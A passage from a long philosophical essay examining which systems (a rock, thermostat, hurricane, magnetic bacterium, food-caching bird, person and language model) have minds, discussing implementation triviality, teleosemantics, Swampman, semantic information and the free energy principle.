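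An automaton with ten parts, each of which can be 0 or 1, shows how strict this is. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint states, and the system must go to the right successor from every one of them. Each successor fixes ten values, so 10,240 values have to be right, and there are more than 10³⁰⁸² possible tables of successors. Once we have chosen ten regions of a rock and two conditions for each region, we can still choose which region stands for which part and which condition counts as 0. That gives about 3.7 billion ways to match the rock to a table, a tiny fraction of the number of possible tables. Three minutes of the rock's history would test only two or three of the 1,024 transitions. The requirement would be far stricter for a brain, which has billions of neurons.

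Someone could still construct a false implementation by having every part of a system record the previous state of every other part. Each history then leaves its own trace again, and the trace can stand for anything. But with ten parts, the records grow tenfold at every step. If each record starts as a single symbol, after 80 steps it is 10⁸⁰ symbols long, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. These false implementations are therefore physically impossible, though still logically possible. Chalmers admitted that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them, perhaps that one uniform mechanism produce each transition. He also thought that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

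### Bishop's two robots

Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that transitions that never happen cannot matter. If we know that the brake on Turing's wheel will stay off, we can throw away half its table, and what remains is a fixed sequence that any clock can match. The same is true of any program once its input is fixed.

Bishop imagines a robot that looks at a red square and reports its colour, and supposes that running its program gives it an experience of red. Engineers then delete, one at a time, the transitions that the program would have used if the input had been different. The robot's behaviour stays the same because it never uses them. The final robot simply steps through a fixed series of states, like clockwork, and by Putnam's method a rock can match that series. Bishop finds it absurd that deleting an unused piece of program could diminish the robot's experience.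 He concludes that if the first robot experiences red, so do the last robot and the rock.

Chalmers objected that the last robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replied that the first robot would also lose its sensitivity if its camera broke and kept sending the image of a red square, yet it would surely still see red. But the broken camera leaves the program intact, so the robot would report a different colour if a different image reached the program. Chalmers had made the same point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brain would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex.

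Bishop's argument is about experience, and it has much less force against functionalism about belief. A belief is partly a matter of what would happen if the evidence changed. If someone swaps the red square for a green one, the first robot changes its report and the clockwork robot doesn't. The robots in between lose this ability gradually as engineers remove parts, and there's nothing absurd about that. Experience seems to be more a matter of what is happening now, which is why the deletions are so puzzling in the case of experience. Anyone who thinks belief depends on experience faces that puzzle too.

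### Several minds in one system

Shagrir accepts that Chalmers has answered the argument about rocks, but worries that one system could still implement several complex automata at once. He describes a two-input electronic gate whose voltages count as low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (above 5). The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

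| Inputs | Output | Reading 1: only high counts as 1 | Reading 2: middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

On the first reading, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the second, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Both readings hold for every possible input, and neither uses strange groupings like "in s₁ or s₃". Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND on both readings. By alternating the two kinds of gate, an engineer can build a chain that runs AND, AND, AND, AND on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Shagrir thinks we could build far larger devices this way, perhaps including one that implements both the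 automaton for a mind and a second, equally complex automaton.

This did not trouble Chalmers. A powerful computer running two AI programs could have two minds, so he suggested ascribing a mind to a system together with an automaton. Shagrir finds this hard to accept, because the additional minds would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it.

We could try to exclude the extra minds by looking at what the outputs do. If a middle voltage moves an arm, it makes sense to count it as 1. Shagrir replies that the arm might move a little at a middle voltage and a lot at a high one, so we would still have to choose whether to count the middle voltage as 0 or 1. If we insist on particular physical movements, a robot with metal arms could never have the same mental states as a person. We could also require the right causal connections with the surroundings, as the philosopher Gualtiero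 Piccinini has proposed for computation, but then the automaton alone would no longer be enough for a mind.

For beliefs, that seems acceptable. A belief about rain should have some connection to rain, and functionalists can include causes and effects outside the head when they define a belief. Whatever we conclude about Shagrir's devices, they are unusual and carefully engineered, so they don't support the claim that an ordinary rock thinks.

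### Does computation depend on an observer?

The dispute returned in 2026 in arguments about whether AI systems could be conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, claims that computation is only a description. It needs an experiencing agent (a "mapmaker") to divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation could not be what makes a mind, because it would already require one.

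Bishop and Nasuto defend a similar view using a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". They concede in a footnote that fewer consistent mappings remain as a system gets more complex, but hold that what it computes still depends on which mapping is chosen.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this confuses labels with causal organisation. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change how the gate would respond to a different input voltage, so the two readings describe the same structure under different names. Unlike a choice of labels, a choice of parts and states can be wrong about the gate, because it leads to predictions that may fail. For example, we could not draw the line between 0 and 1 at 1 volt in Shagrir's gate, because two inputs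 of 2 volts might produce an output above or below 1 volt. Scientists have to choose which variables to study, but Ma and Kanai argue that this choice doesn't create the causal relations the scientists find.

This works better against Bishop and Nasuto's gate than against Shagrir's, because both readings of Shagrir's gate give correct predictions. Ma and Kanai suggest that a system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail. One measure they cite is effective information, the mutual information between a system's inputs and its output when we set every combination of inputs equally often. It is 0.81 bits for the gate read as AND or OR and 0.99 bits for the gate read as having three voltage ranges, so by this measure the gate is really three-valued. Shagrir had already objected that tying minds to the most detailed description is ad hoc, because a person would then lose her mind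 if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

A result about artificial neural networks is more worrying for functionalists. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effects, after translation, as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. This definition covers the counterfactuals Chalmers asked for. But they report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, with no limit on the translation, any network that performs a task and meets a few conditions on its size and form implements every algorithm for that task. The translations are so contrived that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in experiments, despite knowing they existed.

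Geiger and colleagues accept that these are implementations, but argue that not all of them explain anything. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. She might compare the shapes, compare the facial expressions, and then compare the two results. If so, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived translation that fits her answers so far gives no reason to expect this.

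Functionalists can use this test to decide which organisation a system has, but it moves them closer to interpretationists, who also have to rank possible interpretations by how simply and how well they predict. Unlike interpretationists, functionalists also require the predictions to hold when someone intervenes on the system's internal parts.

### The seven cases

The rock has no beliefs on this view, because it implements only trivial automata. The thermostat has none either, unless we require very little for something to count as a belief. Ma and Kanai discuss the metal strip that bends with temperature in many thermostats. It fails their test because it has only one variable, with no other parts to interact with. The hurricane has countless interacting parts, but no known part stores evidence and combines it with goals, so its complexity isn't enough for belief. The magnetic bacterium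 turns like a compass needle, and it has no evident state that would lead it to act differently if it had different goals.

There is good reason to think a food-caching bird has beliefs if its memory of a hiding place can guide its search when it is hungry, and can change when it sees a thief taking the food. It doesn't matter that its brain differs from a mammal's or that it has no words for what it remembers.

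Whether a language model has a mind depends on whether it has internal states that work as the belief about the bridge does, not on whether it runs on silicon or talks well. If researchers altered the state that represents "the bridge is closed", the model's route, estimated arrival time and advice to other drivers should all change to match. Researchers can do this experiment far more easily on a language model than on a brain, because they can read and change every number inside the model.

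## Minds as systems with functions and something at stake

Altering a state inside a language model can show what the state does, but not what it is supposed to do. A state can get something wrong only if it is supposed to do something. Many trees add one ring a year, so the rings carry a lot of information about a tree's age. But a tree that stops growing in a drought and starts again the same summer may add two, and a forester who counts them will think the tree is older than it is. Only the forester has made a mistake, because the rings aren't supposed to indicate the tree's age, just as the rock's wetness wasn't supposed to indicate rain.

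Information of this kind is everywhere. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) points out that physical systems generally become correlated whenever they come into contact. A theory of mind therefore needs something that distinguishes a false belief from a misleading ring.

### Error from function

Teleosemanticists think the missing ingredient is function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) introduces the idea with the heart. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump. So a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet, even if nobody judges it.

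Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan applied this to representation in the 1980s. The usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small black spot crosses its field of view. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's summary, natural selection favoured this response because such spots were usually flies, and eating flies was good for frogs. The frog also snaps at a lead pellet if an experimenter flicks one past it. If a state meant whatever caused it, this would not be an error, and neither would Joan's taking a fox for a cat. On the teleosemantic rule, the frog has made a mistake, because its state means "fly". Snapping benefited frogs only when the state occurred in response to a fly.

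Dretske and Millikan located the function differently. For Dretske, a state represents flies if it came to control behaviour because it indicated flies, so it must once have been a fairly good indicator. Millikan looked at the mechanisms that use the state and asked what had to be true for them to succeed. Her version allows for signals that are usually wrong. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as the few true ones saved enough beavers to keep the habit going.

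The frog example also shows that the theory does not yet settle what a state means. Selection favoured snapping at flies, but it equally favoured snapping at small dark moving things in a place where most of those were flies. Millikan would say that the frog's state means something like "food", since food is what the frog needed. The philosopher Karen Neander argued for "small, dark, moving thing", since that is what the frog's eyes and brain detect. On her reading, the frog makes no error when it snaps at the pellet, and it would be wrong only if its visual system misfired. Both readings allow for mistakes, which the correlation account did not, but they differ on which events are mistakes.

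Function can also come from learning or design. If a rat learns that a tone comes before food, some state in its brain gains control over its behaviour because it occurred with the tone, and that state can then be wrong when something else triggers it. Engineers built a car's fuel gauge to show how much fuel is left, so a stuck needle is in error. This helps with a problem that Virgo and colleagues left open. Whether "up" on their two-state switch stands for a cold room depends on the purpose for which somebody installed the switch, not on anything inside it.

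This view implies that only the products of selection, learning or design can represent anything. That seems right for the rock and the tree rings, but less so for a creature that is exactly like a person except that it has no past.

### Swampman

Davidson described such a creature in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and sits down to write a paper. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the teleosemantic view its heart doesn't have the function of pumping, none of its states has a function, and it has no beliefs.

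Davidson didn't think the copy had thoughts, because it had never learned what any of its words referred to. But many philosophers regard the result as a serious objection to the theory, and *Making AI Intelligible* lists it as "an arguably bad result".

Millikan accepted that Swampman has no beliefs. She regarded teleosemantics as a theory of what beliefs turn out to be, much as chemists discovered what water is. A liquid that only looked like water would not be water. Similarly, a perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit because the bank didn't print it. But the banknote comparison has a weakness. Shops accept genuine notes because of where they came from, so a note's history explains how people treat it. History doesn't explain why Swampman will drive around a closed bridge exactly as Davidson would have. If Davidson would have done so because he believed the bridge was closed, it is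 awkward to say that his copy does it for some other reason.

A milder reply is to require less history. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea did this in his 2018 theory of representation, which allows a history of successful use, and not only evolution, to give brain states their functions. Swampman would then lack beliefs only briefly. Once he has reached for a few cups, and his success has strengthened the brain states that guided his hand, those states have functions. That a creature could acquire beliefs so quickly while hardly changing is still odd, but it is easier to accept than a lifetime without any.

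Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of around 2⁴⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰, a number with almost 14 million digits. Chance will never assemble a bacterium, let alone a person like Swampman, so we will never meet an accidental being that teleosemantics misclassifies. But as with Block's lookup table, the improbability of a counterexample doesn't make the theory correct.

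### Goals of one's own

A fuel gauge's function serves the driver, but some philosophers and biologists think that a mind needs goals of its own, and that these come from the way living things keep themselves in existence. A bacterium uses food to rebuild its membrane and molecular machinery, which it needs to take in more food. If this cycle stops, the bacterium falls apart, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of its ancestry or what any observer thinks. Swampman also has to eat to survive, so he has something at stake from his first minute.

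Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency in 2009. As Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) describe them in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without anyone else drawing the boundary (individuality), start actions rather than only undergo them (interactional asymmetry), and determine its own goals or norms (normativity). A leaf blown by the wind meets none of these conditions. McGregor, who later worked on the proof that every system has an interpretation that fits it, objected in 2016 that the conditions are hard to express mathematically, and preferred to define agents from outside, by the intentional stance. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting a system's behavior is different from finding the mechanism that produces it.

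Keeping oneself going is not enough. A candle flame sustains itself for hours by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing different as the wax runs out. In 2005 Di Paolo added a further requirement, adaptivity: the system must register that it is drifting towards the limits of its survival and act to move away from them. A bacterium that swims towards food when food gets scarce does this, at least in a simple way.

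The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism matters to the mind for another reason. Molecules inside a cell constantly move at random and collide, and the cell persists by biasing this motion in its favour. Engineers design computer chips to avoid such random motion, and a chip's continued existence doesn't depend on which program it runs. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think there is a sharp boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. In January 2026, TIME asked him about a broad sense of "mind" that requires only a clear separation from the environment and some cognitive capacity. He said that a single-celled organism would qualify, but that a plant probably would not because its self is less clearly marked off.

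### Which information matters for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert turned the idea of something at stake into a measurement. They divide the world into a system X and its environment Y, and choose a length of time τ. At the start, X carries some mutual information about Y. They then ask what would happen if they scrambled this information by pairing each system with an environment drawn at random from the same collection, changing nothing else. If the systems do worse over time τ after scrambling, some of the information was helping them survive.

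To compare the two cases, they need a number for how well a system has survived, which they call its viability. They use the negative of its entropy S, the uncertainty about which state the system is in. The reasoning is that only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a body's atoms are alive, so a system that spreads over many possible states has almost certainly died. The value of the information is then

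ΔV = S(after scrambling) − S(without scrambling)

with both entropies measured at time τ.

Their first example is rocks in fields. If we swap the rocks among the fields, about as many will have crumbled to dust after a year as if we had left them in place. A rock may carry half a bit of information about last night's rain, but its survival doesn't depend on that information.

Hurricanes are a harder test, because a hurricane lasts only as long as energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine moving hurricanes around the Caribbean in summer, always to places with warm water below and cool air above. An hour later, the hurricanes are about as intact as if nobody had moved them. So a hurricane can depend on its surroundings without needing to carry any information about which stretch of sea it is over.

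The result is different for food-caching birds. Each bird has hidden its food and stored the locations in its brain. If we move the birds to random environments, their memories no longer match where the food is, and more of them die over a year, so the information helped them survive.

This also gets around the symmetry of mutual information, because scrambling it harms the bird and not the forest.

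Complete scrambling shows whether any information matters, but not how much. To measure how much, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information. They merge some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer distinguish between them, and look for the merging that destroys the most information without reducing viability. They call the information that remains semantic information.

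They illustrate this with a simulated agent in a row of five places. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is. Because the food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, this knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent moves one place at a time towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If it goes without food for too long, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death.

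When the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so the difference between these places doesn't matter. Merging them leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and the information needed to tell those apart is

2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

About 60 per cent of what the agent knows is meaningful to it. If we scramble everything it knows, its viability after five steps falls by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit it held.

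Acquiring one bit of information at room temperature generally takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, which is an extremely small amount. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the energy gained by knowing where to find a hamburger that contains a million joules. If the hamburger is in one of two places and there is time to visit only one, knowing which place is one bit of information, and it yields an extra half a million joules on average. An organism that can move can therefore gain a great deal from knowing a little about its surroundings.

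### What the measure leaves to the observer

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary, how long we follow the system, and which initial distribution of systems and environments we use. We also have to choose what counts as viability and how to measure and scramble the information.

The effect of the timescale is the easiest to see. Over one minute, a bird with a useless memory stays as healthy as any other, and after a hundred years every bird is dead, so the information has no value on either timescale. For people, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales between about a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, and a hundred years. The boundary of the system also matters, because if we count the bird and its patch of forest as one system, the match between memory and hiding place is no longer information about the environment.

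The initial distribution is more troublesome, because it determines whether hurricanes count as carrying valuable information. Suppose the collection includes deserts with calm air as well as warm seas with hurricanes. Scrambling will then put some hurricanes over deserts, where they will quickly fall apart, and the measure may show that hurricanes do carry valuable information. The original result holds because a hurricane could last in every environment in the collection. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose making the choice less arbitrary by picking the boundary, timescale and distribution that give the highest value, and using this to search for agents automatically. But that would favour choices that raise the value for hurricanes as well as for birds.

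Kolchinsky and Wolpert also have trouble accounting for error. They allow for misrepresentation when information has negative value, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. This covers systems that systematically misuse information, but not ordinary mistakes. They define a state's content as the probabilities of the various environments given that state, after scrambling away whatever doesn't matter. Suppose a bird's memory state occurs with seeds under the oak nine times in ten and under the pine once. The state's content is then "90 per cent oak, 10 per cent pine", so a bird that finds nothing under the oak has not been wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and it seems that a function is still needed to make the state mean "oak".

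The measure is also too narrow to cover everything people know. If someone knew who won every football match of the past fifty years, scrambling that knowledge would not shorten her life, so the measure would count it as meaningless. Teleosemantics handles this case better because it allows learning to give a state a function unrelated to survival. The physical measure is good evidence that a system has something at stake, but a poor guide to what the system believes.

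### Are an AI agent's goals borrowed?

In November 2026 a philosopher argued in The Conversation that AI agents have no minds because their goals belong to people. The philosopher starts from Brentano's idea that mental states are about something, and adds that being about something is an activity of the mind. On this view, thinking and perceiving are attempts to pick out some part of the world, even when seeing feels passive. A mental state is a task that serves a goal, so a system without goals of its own can't have mental states. A book, for example, contains words that refer to things, but it doesn't have the goal of referring to them.

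The author grants that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals. But a sub-goal makes sense only as part of a larger aim, as when a footballer tries to run past a defender in order to score, and an AI agent's larger aim comes from the people who program and instruct it. Living things generate their own goals because their thinking developed out of the processes that keep their bodies fed, warm and alive. The author concludes that an ant is more likely to be conscious than an AI agent, though an artificial form of life might one day be conscious.

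In *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland argue that human thought and language models rest on the same principles. But they too hold that current AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", according to Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026). In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) hypothesizes that people find this hard to believe because their brains treat fluency as a sign of a living, vulnerable creature, even when they know the program isn't one. Until recently, only such creatures could hold a fluent conversation.

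One reply is that we did not choose our ultimate goals either. People get hungry and love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Dennett imagined a person who builds a robot to guard him while he hibernates for centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots without instructions. Dennett argued that anyone who says the robot's goals are merely its owner's should also say that our goals are merely our genes', since natural selection shaped our bodies as survival machines for our genes.

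A defender of the argument can answer that genes and natural selection have no purposes for us to serve, and that the person who eats is the one who stays alive. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because a goal now counts as one's own if pursuing it keeps one in existence, rather than if nobody else set it. That seems too strict. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies, and it would be strange to say that eating was the salmon's own goal but spawning wasn't.

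The step from goals to mental states is weaker still. When a person hears a crash and comes to believe that a shelf has fallen, she isn't carrying out a task. Even when there is a task, somebody else may have set it. A bookkeeper who doesn't care about the company can still have false beliefs about its accounts. Defenders could reply that the bookkeeper has other goals. They could add that a creature with no goals could not believe anything, which may be true, but the article does not show it.

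Shea (2026) reaches a more limited conclusion in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*. He holds that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these are externally imposed, even when an agent starts to pursue goals its developers did not want. He thinks living organisms have purposes of their own, though not because they are made of organic matter, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop in the same direction. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), he argues that agency is partly a matter of degree, and that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better mechanisms for keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at a single purpose. An AI system could have many of these mechanisms while all its purposes were externally imposed.

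### Functions from training

The other reply is that language models get functions from training, whether or not they have goals of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy the main conditions set by theories of representation, including teleosemantics. A toad's fly-detecting states spread because toads that had them caught more flies. Training likewise keeps an arrangement of weights because that arrangement reduces the model's prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random, whereas weight changes during training are not. This difference doesn't seem to matter, since animal learning isn't random either, and teleosemanticists accept that it confers functions.

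A more serious question is which functions training confers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the first stage of training compares the model's prediction only with the token that actually came next. If many of the training texts wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Sydney" in those texts does well, and nothing in the procedure penalizes it for the false statement. The model's function would then be to produce probable text, and it would be in error only when it predicted badly.

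Later training is different because people or automatic checks penalise answers for being false or incoherent. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that this can give a model functions that involve the world and not just words. They are more doubtful that the first stage alone can do this, but allow for exceptions. For example, if the training text contains enough records of a game, a model may learn the rules. An internal state that tracked the position would then survive training because it matched the position, which makes the next move easier to predict.

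A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, so one could say that the model's function is to produce what raters approve of, just as one could say that the frog's is to detect black dots. This reading fits automatic checks less well. A program either runs or crashes, and a state that helped a model write working code did so because it represented the code correctly. So the case for functions that involve the world is strongest where the reward depended on the world and not on a person's opinion of it.

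In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue from what ChatGPT does that it is a complete cognitive agent. Teleosemantics supports only the weaker claim that a trained model can represent things and be wrong about them. It doesn't imply that the model has anything to lose, since a model that gets every answer wrong continues to exist unchanged unless someone deletes it.

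### The seven cases

The rock has no function and nothing at stake, so it has no mind on any version of this view. The hurricane has no mind either. It lasts, but nothing selected or trained it, and on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's assumptions its survival doesn't depend on information.

A thermostat represents temperature because somebody designed it to. If you hold ice against it, it misrepresents the room's temperature, however an observer interprets it. But a cold room isn't bad for the thermostat, so those who require a mind to have goals of its own will say that its error is really a failure to do what its owner wanted.

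The magnetic bacterium meets these criteria much better than it met those of functionalism. Selection favoured its magnets because they led its ancestors away from oxygen, so in a reversed field it misrepresents the direction of safe water. It has a function and something at stake in about the simplest form possible, though Dretske did not think this was enough for a full belief.

The food-caching bird and the person clearly qualify. Both have states that evolution and learning shaped to track things, and both need many of those states to be right in order to stay alive.

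Holders of this view divide over the language model. Those who care only about function should accept that some of its states represent the world, especially where training rewarded it for getting facts right. Those who also require self-maintenance should deny that it has a mind, however well it reasons, because its reasoning does nothing to keep it in existence. This second group would have to reconsider if engineers built a system that had to find its own power and repair its own parts, and that stopped permanently if it failed.

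## Inference in everything that persists

Like a bacterium, a machine that had to find its own power would last only while it stayed within certain limits. A stone also stays within limits, often for thousands of years. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have argued that persisting in this way is an elementary kind of inference. If they are right, something continuous with mind is very common, and a person differs from a stone only in degree.

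As Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) recount in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, Friston and others argued in 2006 that living things such as brains resist disorder by minimising a quantity called free energy. This quantity measures information and is different from free energy in chemistry. In 2013 Friston extended the argument to any lasting system with a statistical boundary.

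### From persistence to inference

The argument starts from the premise that any thing has states it is usually in and tends to return to. A fish is nearly always in water. Theorists describe this pattern with a probability distribution over the thing's states. If the distribution holds steady only because energy keeps flowing through the system, they call it a nonequilibrium steady state. The "surprise" of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability under this distribution, so a fish on dry land is in a very surprising state regardless of what it feels. A lasting system drifts back towards its probable states after random disturbances, and on average this drift lowers its surprise. The system may also circulate among equally probable states, as an animal does when it breathes in and out.

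The next step is to separate the thing from its surroundings. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a burglar alarm that goes off when it detects movement, which may come from a burglar or from the neighbour's cat. Once we know that something moved, knowing it was the cat doesn't help us further in working out whether the alarm went off, so the movement screens off the cat from the alarm. A Markov blanket is a set of states that screens off two other sets from each other in this way. Friston calls those two sets the internal and external states. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states do not directly affect, and active states, which the external states do not directly affect. In an animal these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles.

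Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability distribution over external states, so we can let the internal state stand for the distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a stone's surface is at 30 degrees, its core averages 24 degrees and the sun is out 90 per cent of the time. A core temperature of 24 degrees then stands for a 90 per cent chance of sunshine. As the stone warms and cools, its changing core temperature stands for a series of such distributions, and a theorist can describe this as the stone updating its estimate of the weather.

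Free energy measures how well the system is doing at this. In its simplest form it is

F = −log₂ P(b) + Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / P(x | b)]

where b is the state of the blanket, x runs over the possible states of the outside, and q is the distribution that the internal state stands for. The first term is the surprise of b (in the full theory it covers the internal state too). The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

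The dark clouds from earlier appear on 32 per cent of mornings, so seeing them carries log₂ (1/0.32), or 1.64 bits of surprise, and should raise the estimated chance of rain from 20 per cent to 50. If someone's internal state then stands for 50 per cent, the divergence is zero and the free energy is 1.64 bits. If she ignores the clouds and stays at 20 per cent, the divergence is 0.28 bits and the free energy 1.92. If she jumps to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.53 bits and the free energy 2.17. Changing the internal state, which Friston's school calls perception, can reduce only the divergence. Changing the active states, which the school calls action, can reduce the surprise itself, as when the stranded fish flops back into the sea. The free energy principle is the claim that the internal and active states of any system that persists behind a Markov blanket move, on average, as if to lower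 its free energy.

### Why stones are included

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, accept that the principle applies to stones, on a suitable timescale, as well as to people. They also reject any principled line between cognitive systems and merely physical ones. They argue that drawing such a line commits one to a sort of *élan vital*, the special life force some biologists once believed in, because it implies that learning and perception don't rest on the physical laws that govern a stone. They see cognition as a more complicated version of what simpler systems already do.

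This argument shows only that minds break no laws of physics, which is consistent with every view considered so far. A calculator and a brick also obey the same laws, but only the calculator adds, and we can explain that difference without a life force. So a functionalist can distinguish cognition from other physical processes without being a dualist.

The claim about stones is also weaker than it sounds. Ramstead and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability distribution, not a belief in the ordinary sense, which has content that is true or false. They describe the principle as a way to write theories of systems that look as if they infer, not as a statement about what things really are. But they add that nobody can meaningfully distinguish a system that really infers from one that only looks as if it does, at least without breaking through the blanket to look inside.

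### How many systems meet the conditions

The temperature of a stone's surface is not a Markov blanket between the core and the sky, because it doesn't screen off one from the other, even though the sky can affect the core only through the surface. Suppose the surface is at 20 degrees. If the core is warmer than that, the surface has probably been hotter and is now cooling, so the sun has probably gone in. If the core is colder, the surface is probably warming up, so the sun is probably out. We can therefore learn something about the sky from the core's temperature that we can't learn from the surface temperature alone. Adding the rate at which the surface is warming would help, but it would also change what we count as the blanket.

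In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that papers on the principle had defined the blanket in two ways, by which states directly influence which and by which states are statistically independent given the others. They proved that neither definition implies the other. They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of 2013, taken at face value. One later paper had added an assumption that rules out some of the circulating flows. Under that assumption, the states connect in a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. The sensory states then have no direct effect on the internal states, so it is doubtful that they should be called sensory.

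Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but that none refuted the principle, because it applies only to systems that meet both conditions. They thought the chain might be common where parts affect only their neighbours, as in a simple cell that senses with its surface and acts with the internal filaments just beneath it.

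Biehl and colleagues also noted that the gap between q and the true posterior can be arbitrarily large. Friston and colleagues found this unremarkable, since inference can be approximate. But whether the stone's "beliefs" can be wrong depends on how we choose q. If we define q as exactly the distribution that goes with each state of the blanket, it can never be wrong, just as the bird that finds nothing under the oak has made no mistake by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of content. If we allow q to differ from that distribution, the stone can be wrong by any amount, but nothing about the stone determines which q to use, so we decide what counts as a mistake.

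If the principle covers only systems that meet both conditions, it may cover few. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined about the simplest systems that could qualify, in which the parts influence each other weakly and in proportion to their states, with some random noise. They found that the conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters. The conditions required a symmetry between how the system acts on its environment and how the environment acts on it, which is highly unusual in living things. For example, light changes the state of an eye far more than the eye changes the light.

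Aguilera and colleagues also questioned inferring an animal's behaviour from averages. Even where the conditions hold, the mathematics gives the average direction of change over all the times the blanket is in a certain state. What a particular animal does next depends on how it reached that state. They compare this with evolution. A population may on average act in ways that maximise its fitness, but we can infer little from this about what one animal will do, and an animal that tried to work out how to maximise its fitness would probably behave quite differently from any real one.

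Defenders have mostly answered the charge of narrowness. Heins and Da Costa (2022) point out in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* that whether a kind of system is rare depends on which systems we expect to find. In the simplest case, an internal and an external part are independent, given everything else, if a certain sum is zero. Each term in the sum multiplies an entry from a list of circulating flows by the matching entry from a list of statistical links. If parts interact only with their neighbours, both lists are mostly zeros. Suppose each list has three non-zero entries in random places. The sum is zero if none of these entries line up, and the chance of that is about 29 per cent with ten places and about 99 per cent with a thousand. So blankets should become common as systems grow, though Heins and Da Costa leave checking this in realistic models to future work.

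A large system also contains so many pairs of internal and external parts that some will fail the test by chance, even if nearly all pass. The later results are therefore about approximate blankets. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, cites a proof that essentially all systems have blankets as the number of dimensions grows, if we accept "soft" ones that are not entirely sealed. The published version of *On Bayesian mechanics* likewise concludes that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets".

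In a separate reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) grant that Aguilera and colleagues found an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the flow of a system's most probable state. But they say Aguilera's group misread how surprise and free energy behave at their minima.

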